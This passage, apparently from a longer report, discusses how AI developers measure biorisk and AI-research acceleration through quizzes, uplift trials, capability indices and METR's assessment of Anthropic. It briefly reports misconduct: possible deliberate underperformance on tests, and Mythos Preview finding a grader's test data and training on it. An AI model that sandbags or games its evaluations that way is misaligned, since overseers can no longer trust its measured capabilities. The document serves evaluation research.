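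The baseline has to stay fixed for this comparison to work. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless practice task with ordinary tools, and each of five successive models raises the success rate by 5 points, reaching 35% with the last. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor might dismiss every increase as minor, even though the total increase over ordinary tools is 25 points. This is a good reason for OpenAI to specify the tools of 2021 as its baseline and for Google to specify a world without generative AI. Google does consider other companies' models later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Under its framework, the added risk is probably low if a similar model with weak safeguards is already public.

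The source of the advice does affect what a developer can infer from a test. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance its model could guide a novice through the whole task. A model with that ability would pass a quiz 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time, because it can often answer from stored facts alone. Failing would lower the developer's estimate to 3%, but passing would raise it only to 28%. Once nearly every new model passes, whether or not it could guide a novice, a pass barely changes the estimate.

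Failing a quiz is reassuring only if the task requires what the quiz measures, and a model that fails a closed-book quiz may still give good advice when it can search the web. A refusal can also look like ignorance, and OpenAI's framework covers the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes the opposite error, in which a model seems to have a dangerous capability but may be relying on "brittle 'memorization'" of similar tasks it has seen before.

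The source of a model's success also affects which safeguards will work. The primer lists removing knowledge of certain subjects as a possible safeguard, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show that developers can do this with little damage to general skills. But if a model succeeds by reading papers and reasoning about them, developers can't remove that skill without making the model worse at ordinary science. They have to control how people use the model instead, for example by blocking dangerous conversations and checking who gets access.

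Knowledge and capability matter to different degrees for the two kinds of threshold. Much of the relevant information about a known weapon already exists, so a model that finds and explains it well could be dangerous without discovering anything. Nobody has written instructions for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so a model that helps to develop one must at least apply what it knows to a new problem. However, a model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can make a known, regulated agent without human help, which would be a great advance in ability but not necessarily in originality.

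### Multiple-choice tests and the Virology Capabilities Test

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. Ho and Berg work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

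The companies relied mostly on three public tests. One was WMDP, the set of questions about hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues used to check their filtered models. Its designers wanted to help researchers remove such knowledge from models. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than real work.

Another was LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as reading figures and planning experiments. In one part, the model has to spot errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the mistakes people really make. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could just look up the correct procedure.

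The third, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), is much harder. Its questions describe problems in laboratory work, often with images, and its designers tried to write questions whose answers aren't on the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that specialists gain from experience and seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise.

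In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology tests. By mid-2025, they had nearly reached the maximum score on most of these tests, but not on VCT. Models still have room to improve on VCT, though the best now score far above the experts. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December by SecureBio, the organisation behind VCT, reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, three points above GPT-6 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

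SecureBio left out questions the model refused to answer when scoring. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right, it scores 60% by this method, compared with 48% if refusals counted as wrong. The first figure is a better guide to what the model can do, while the second is closer to what an ordinary user would get from it.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on VCT-v2, which was designed to make shortcuts harder, as on the original VCT. If its original score had depended heavily on shortcuts, we would expect a drop, as with the altered versions of other benchmarks. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the revised questions might be easier in other ways. On SecureBio's other tests, Astra did slightly better than earlier models on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge, so its gain on VCT doesn't indicate a general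 advance in biology.

VCT is also an exception to the rule that a low score is reassuring. Experts scored about 22% on it and can presumably do laboratory work in their own fields, so a high score can't be necessary for doing that work or giving useful advice about it. A model that scored 20% would be roughly level with them. Ho and Berg consider a score above the experts' more worrying than full marks on an easier quiz, which seems right. But a model that can choose the right answer to a well-described problem may still be unable to help a beginner who can't describe the problem properly.

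### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which the company had not required for earlier models. Anthropic's statement, quoted by Ho and Berg, called this "a precautionary and provisional action". The company cited improvements in the model's "knowledge and capabilities" related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it had concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

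The phrase "knowledge and capabilities" combines two things that evaluators usually want to separate, but Anthropic didn't have to separate them for this decision. Its earlier models had been easy to clear because they did badly on the tests. Opus 4 did well, so Anthropic could no longer clear it on those grounds, whether the model had stored more facts or become a better adviser. A developer would need to separate the two to show that a high-scoring model was safe.

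OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks. In *ChatGPT agent*, the company says it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Ho and Berg reviewed the evidence for Anthropic's precaution and judged the decision "largely justified". They concluded that existing tests did not strongly show that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but did show that the risk was plausible, and that nothing else ruled it out.

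Their verdict is reasonable because a missing safeguard could do far more harm than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and sometimes blocks legitimate biologists, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. Based on estimates for the COVID-19 pandemic, Karnofsky thinks trillions of dollars in damages are plausible. If the lack of a safeguard raised the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by even one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $1 billion.

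But if developers give every strong model the same rating as a precaution, because they can't rule out the risk, the rating no longer shows which models are more dangerous. It also doesn't show whether any of them could guide a novice through the task.

Ho and Berg's strongest criticism was that outsiders couldn't check most of the other tests. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, but many of the descriptions left out how the evaluators marked the answers or how hard they had tried to get the model to do well. Some secrecy is sensible when a test contains dangerous information, but that doesn't explain withholding the range of possible scores. Developers also have a motive to test lightly, since a worrying result means extra work and delay. Ho and Berg suggest that independent evaluators may deserve more trust.

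### Tacit knowledge and access to laboratories

Some sceptics think that even a perfect score on VCT would show little about the danger, because laboratory work depends on physical skill. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Ryle's cook, for example, can read "knead until smooth" in a recipe but still has to learn how smooth dough feels. Even a model trained on every relevant paper can't pass on this kind of knowledge in a text conversation, and a multiple-choice question can't test whether a person has it.

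Ho and Berg think this objection is partly right. Expert discussions of the risks treat physical skill as important, but not clearly more important than other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge isn't physical. For example, a specialist can tell someone which of five possible faults is the most likely, even if nobody has published the answer. A model might also make up for some of a beginner's clumsiness by giving feedback. The Carnegie primer suggests testing whether a model can diagnose a problem from a participant's photo of their work.

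The other main objection is that a weapons project needs equipment and materials that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely cover this. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one, and Ho and Berg add that many people already have such access. Karnofsky argues that the same model is less dangerous in a society that controls the key materials well. The threshold for a model therefore depends partly on factors unrelated to AI.

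### Trials with people

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people, while quizzes give only indirect evidence. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal version in which determined people without expertise would try to produce a weapon. All of them would have search engines and textbooks, and everyone outside the control group would also have the model. Nobody could run this trial, since it would mean making weapons, so the primer suggests using harmless tasks that present the same kinds of difficulty.

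The control group is essential because some people would succeed without the model. Random assignment also matters because, if participants chose their own group, those who picked the model might already be better at using computers or more eager to finish.

Suppose 30 of 50 people succeed at a task with a model's help, and 25 of 50 succeed in the control group. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29. Hard tasks need even larger trials. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 10% with it, the model has doubled the success rate, but a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed an effect that matters.

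Most of the trials that companies had described by mid-2025 were done on paper. In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, which concerned plans for acquiring a biological weapon, the score with internet access alone was 25%. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of that score and set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times. Ho and Berg noticed that reaching this threshold would take a score of 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, even a perfect plan would have shown only a fourfold uplift. The threshold makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores.

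Multiples are also hard to compare between trials. Rises from 5% to 20% and from 25% to 40% are both 15 percentage points, but the first is a fourfold uplift and the second is 1.6-fold. The same improvement can therefore look much larger in a trial with a weaker control group.

Meta ran a text-based trial for Llama 3 as well. Such trials test planning and understanding better than a quiz because participants have to ask their own questions and decide what to believe. But participants don't carry out their plans, so the trials don't address the objection about physical skill. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had funded longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect the risk.

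Ho and Berg warn that laboratory trials may overestimate the danger if the practice task is too easy, or if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. Trials may also underestimate the danger if they end too soon, since a real attacker could keep trying for longer and might be more determined than a volunteer.

Evaluators can also run a trial with a human expert in place of the model. The Carnegie primer proposes giving one group of novices a chat channel to a specialist and comparing it with a group that has none. If the novices did no better with the specialist, an AI model that matched the specialist probably wouldn't help them much either. If they did much better, the transcripts would show where they needed help, and evaluators could turn those exchanges into cheaper tests.

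An ordinary uplift trial can't show whether the model helped by supplying facts or by solving problems. Some indication would come from adding a third group that has no model but gets a well-chosen set of documents containing all the facts needed for the harmless task. If this group did as well as the group with the model, the model's main contribution was probably finding the information. If it did much worse, the model must also have helped its users understand and apply the information.

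### Tests for new weapons

OpenAI now has separate tests for its two biological thresholds, as its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows. It rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Since models have already reached High, the important question is how close they are to helping an expert develop something new.

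A quiz is poorly suited to answering that question, because the examiner must already know the answers. Karnofsky points to an older approach, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The experiment tested how far general training and public knowledge could take them. Karnofsky suggests a modern equivalent in which people with some expertise use a model to attempt harmless tasks that normally require a top specialist.

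*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorised the result, but knowledge of similar experiments will help it.

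If each of the only twenty-one results provided one yes-or-no question and a model got 70% of them right, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so its score would be hard to distinguish from guessing. Predicting the outcome of a harmless experiment is also different from designing a dangerous one. Accurate prediction may still be a useful early sign, because a researcher who can predict which ideas will fail needs to run fewer experiments.

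Another exploratory test, EUREKA-Bench, has the model develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy and grades its novelty separately. This is a sensible way to separate knowledge from capability, because a model could do well on accuracy alone by reproducing a published method, or on novelty alone with a strange method that doesn't work. The novelty grade depends on the grader's knowledge of earlier work, however, and the unit distance proof showed how hard it can be to trace where a model's ideas came from. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, likewise lists prediction tasks about proteins alongside a test of "biorisk knowledge".

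A third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. It tests independence more than originality, so it is closer to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about working without human intervention. But because the project is simulated, the model never has to deal with a contaminated sample or a broken machine.

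Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is harder still to turn into a test. Evaluators would have to show that a well-funded team with the model could get from the first design to the finished weapon without a world-leading specialist. There are only a few hundred such specialists to compare the model with, and no safe task covers the whole process. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and expects developers to make a reasoned case instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

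## Combined scores across many tests, and the threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, unlike its thresholds for weapons, includes a number. The company can reach the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before. To measure that speedup, Anthropic needs a single figure for a model's overall ability, so it has to combine scores from many tests that reward knowledge and skill in different proportions.

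### Factor analysis

Suppose four models take two tests of facts and two of reasoning:

| Model | History | Geography | Logic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 78% | 42% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 42% | 82% | 80% |
| D | 40% | 38% | 38% | 40% |

History and geography scores rise and fall together, with a correlation above 0.99, and so do logic and algebra scores. But a model's history score doesn't help predict its logic score. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain this pattern. Here it would find two, and we would probably name them knowledge and reasoning. The names are our interpretation, because the method only finds which scores go together.

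If nobody had built B or C, and every model were like A, like D or somewhere in between, all four scores would rise and fall together, and the analysis would find a single factor in the same tests. The number of factors therefore depends on which models the researchers include as well as on what the tests require.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Later studies found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor and a smaller one combining subject knowledge with reading and writing. Using a related method, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation between models.

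A dominant factor may mean that models have one general capability, or only that larger models gain knowledge and skill together. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary would share a factor because both increase with age. Training probably increases models' knowledge and skill together in a similar way. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, and Ruan and colleagues found that their main component rose with training compute.

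Experiments that change knowledge and skill separately are more informative. A 360-million-parameter model with an external store of facts roughly matched GPT-4o mini on one factual test, though it was far less capable overall. Filtering biology out of the training data removed facts but hardly changed scores on general tests. These models resemble B and C in the table. The single factor is good evidence that developers have usually improved knowledge and skill together, but weak evidence that the two are the same.

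### What each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score individual questions on 18 scales, instead of looking for correlations between tests. Several kinds of knowledge and reasoning have separate scales. The egg question, for example, might demand little knowledge and moderate quantitative reasoning, while a question about a rare mineral might demand a lot of knowledge and no reasoning. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

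This method could distinguish B from C without comparing them to other models. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mainly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on the reasoning scales. However, as with the sorted medical questions, a model that has memorised the solution to a hard problem will get credit for reasoning.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out which abilities a benchmark requires by damaging the model. They defined ten abilities, including recalling facts and reasoning about time, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then found the weights that mattered most for each ability, set about 1% of the weights in certain layers to zero and retested the model on ten benchmarks. They calculated

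impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.3% on GSM8K, and 74.2% after its "quantitative reasoning" weights were removed. Guessing would score about 0% on GSM8K, so the impact of removing them is 3.1/77.3, or 4%. Most of the benchmarks depended on several abilities. GSM8K is meant to test mathematics, but it depended most on recalling facts and on understanding how the things in a passage are related.

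But the effects are small. A model that still solves 74% of the problems evidently has most of its quantitative skill in other weights. Removing the weights for recalling facts raised the score on LogiQA, a logic test, by one or two points. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge makes wrong answers more likely, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Placing models and tests on one scale

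Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability, *b* is difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model succeeds 27% of the time when its ability is one unit below the difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when its ability is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

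Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks, treating a model's score as its chance of success. The models don't all need to take the same tests. Suppose model E scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on a second, which makes the second two units harder. If model F takes only the second benchmark and scores 73%, it must be two units more able than E.

Like a single factor, the index combines knowledge and skill, and it also counts memorised answers as ability. Suppose a new model has the same skill as its predecessor and would solve half the questions on every benchmark, but has memorised the answers to 20% of them. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, which puts it about 0.4 units ahead on the index. If every new model had memorised the same share, their order would stay the same, but all their ratings would be too high. Contamination seldom changes rankings,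 but it can distort estimates of the rate of progress, which depend on the distances between models.

To make progress look faster, contamination has to increase from one generation to the next. Suppose last year's model had memorised nothing and had an ability of 0, and this year's has a true ability of 1. To appear to have reached 2, which would double the apparent rate of progress, it would need to have memorised the share of questions in the last column:

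| Benchmark difficulty | Last year's score | This year's true score | Score needed to look twice as fast | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 56% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 8% |

Contamination would have to be very large to explain the gain from last year's model to this year's on benchmarks of medium difficulty, but a modest leak of test questions would be enough on very hard ones. If last year's model had also memorised some questions, this year's would need to have memorised even more to produce the same gain.

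Easy benchmarks cause a different problem. A rise from 95% to 98% raises a model's estimated ability about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, so a few lucky answers or faulty questions can noticeably change the estimate. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that questions are most informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and that such questions become more expensive to write as models improve.

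### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's models reach the AI research threshold in its policy if they can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Acceleration counts if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, aggregate capabilities improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

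Progress at twice the normal rate means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computation used and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. A year at double speed therefore needs an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Reaching the threshold calls for additional safeguards, including keeping logs of all critical AI development work and having an outside expert review Anthropic's risk reports. The company worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Memorised test answers wouldn't cause such a loop, but they could make aggregate capabilities appear to rise faster.

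Anthropic adapted Epoch's index to track overall capabilities. Its version, the AECI, uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company plots the scores of its best models over time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 15 points a year and then by 30, the ratio would be 2.

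In April 2026, when Anthropic added Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains to human research done without much help from AI. It also warned that the result was sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and that few of them were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

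Anthropic regards the index mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI probably isn't speeding it up, but a steeper slope could have causes other than AI.

### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

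Bot Mutiny also gives METR's estimates from the AECI:

| Analysis | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that figure.

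*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, offers another reading of the graph, in which a one-off jump with the Mythos models is followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This reading also fits the data quite well. The steeper slope would still be a substantial acceleration, but less than the threshold requires. With so few models on the graph, the data can hardly show which reading is right.

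Anthropic's position changed during the year. In August, it said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

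In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from its current models. The policy allows this because its wording is "observe or expect". The decision therefore doesn't rest on benchmark scores alone, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a score.

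### How much faster would researchers have to work?

One way to check the slope is to ask whether AI helps researchers enough to produce it. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an effect roughly ten times larger, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

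Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates a much lower requirement. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace would require them to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the effect on researchers has to be the square of the effect on algorithms, or about four to nine times. Because each new idea is harder to find than the last, Cotra suggests that keeping up the faster pace now takes about a tenfold effect.

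Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold effect. That is more than enough by Cotra's estimate, but far less than the roughly fortyfold effect that Anthropic's April calculation implies. The self-reports are also weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

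### Could memorisation or practice explain the slope?

Contamination alone probably can't explain the AECI's rise. By the calculation above, to double the apparent rate of increase, a model would have to memorise a large share of most benchmarks, and much more than its predecessors did. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal, so their questions are less likely to appear in text collected from the web. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's confidence about its internal tests is justified, and a small leak in a few very hard tests could still have some effect.

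Training aimed at the tests is a better rival explanation. A developer that tracks internal benchmarks will naturally choose training methods that improve those scores, even if it never trains on the questions. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers might suggest that Anthropic's index exaggerates its progress. METR offers two other explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the second is right, tuning would make Anthropic's progress look smaller relative to its competitors'.

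Unpublished problems provide some evidence of real improvement. In outside testing before its release, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main ideas behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But this was one project, and it gave the model unusually clear and fast feedback.

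Evaluators also have to stop models from contaminating a test while taking it. In one of Anthropic's forecasting tasks, Mythos Preview found the test data that the grading program used and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores.

METR's time horizons offer a broader check. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. This is similar to item response theory, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

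*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the older set fell in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. It also argued that developers were already training on the same kinds of task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are unlikely to have succeeded on newly written tasks of that length by recalling solutions.

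These results are strong evidence that models have become more capable, but weaker evidence that the pace of progress has doubled. METR's original study, in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in 2024 and early 2025. The new rate is nearly twice the long-run rate but only slightly faster than the rate for 2024 and early 2025, which covers much of METR's baseline period for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and the time horizons cover public models from all developers, while METR's assessment of Anthropic included unreleased models.

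Using new tasks also doesn't rule out that a model has practised on similar ones. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which makes it less likely that the gains are confined to tasks with easily checked answers.

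Gains from narrow practice may still count towards this threshold. AI research includes a lot of programming and optimisation, so a model trained heavily on such tasks could speed up research without getting better at anything else. But research also involves judging which ideas are worth testing and noticing when a result is wrong. In April, Anthropic's staff listed judgement, verification and managing ambiguous week-long tasks among Mythos Preview's main weaknesses. Improvement in any of these would barely raise an index built mostly from well-specified tests.
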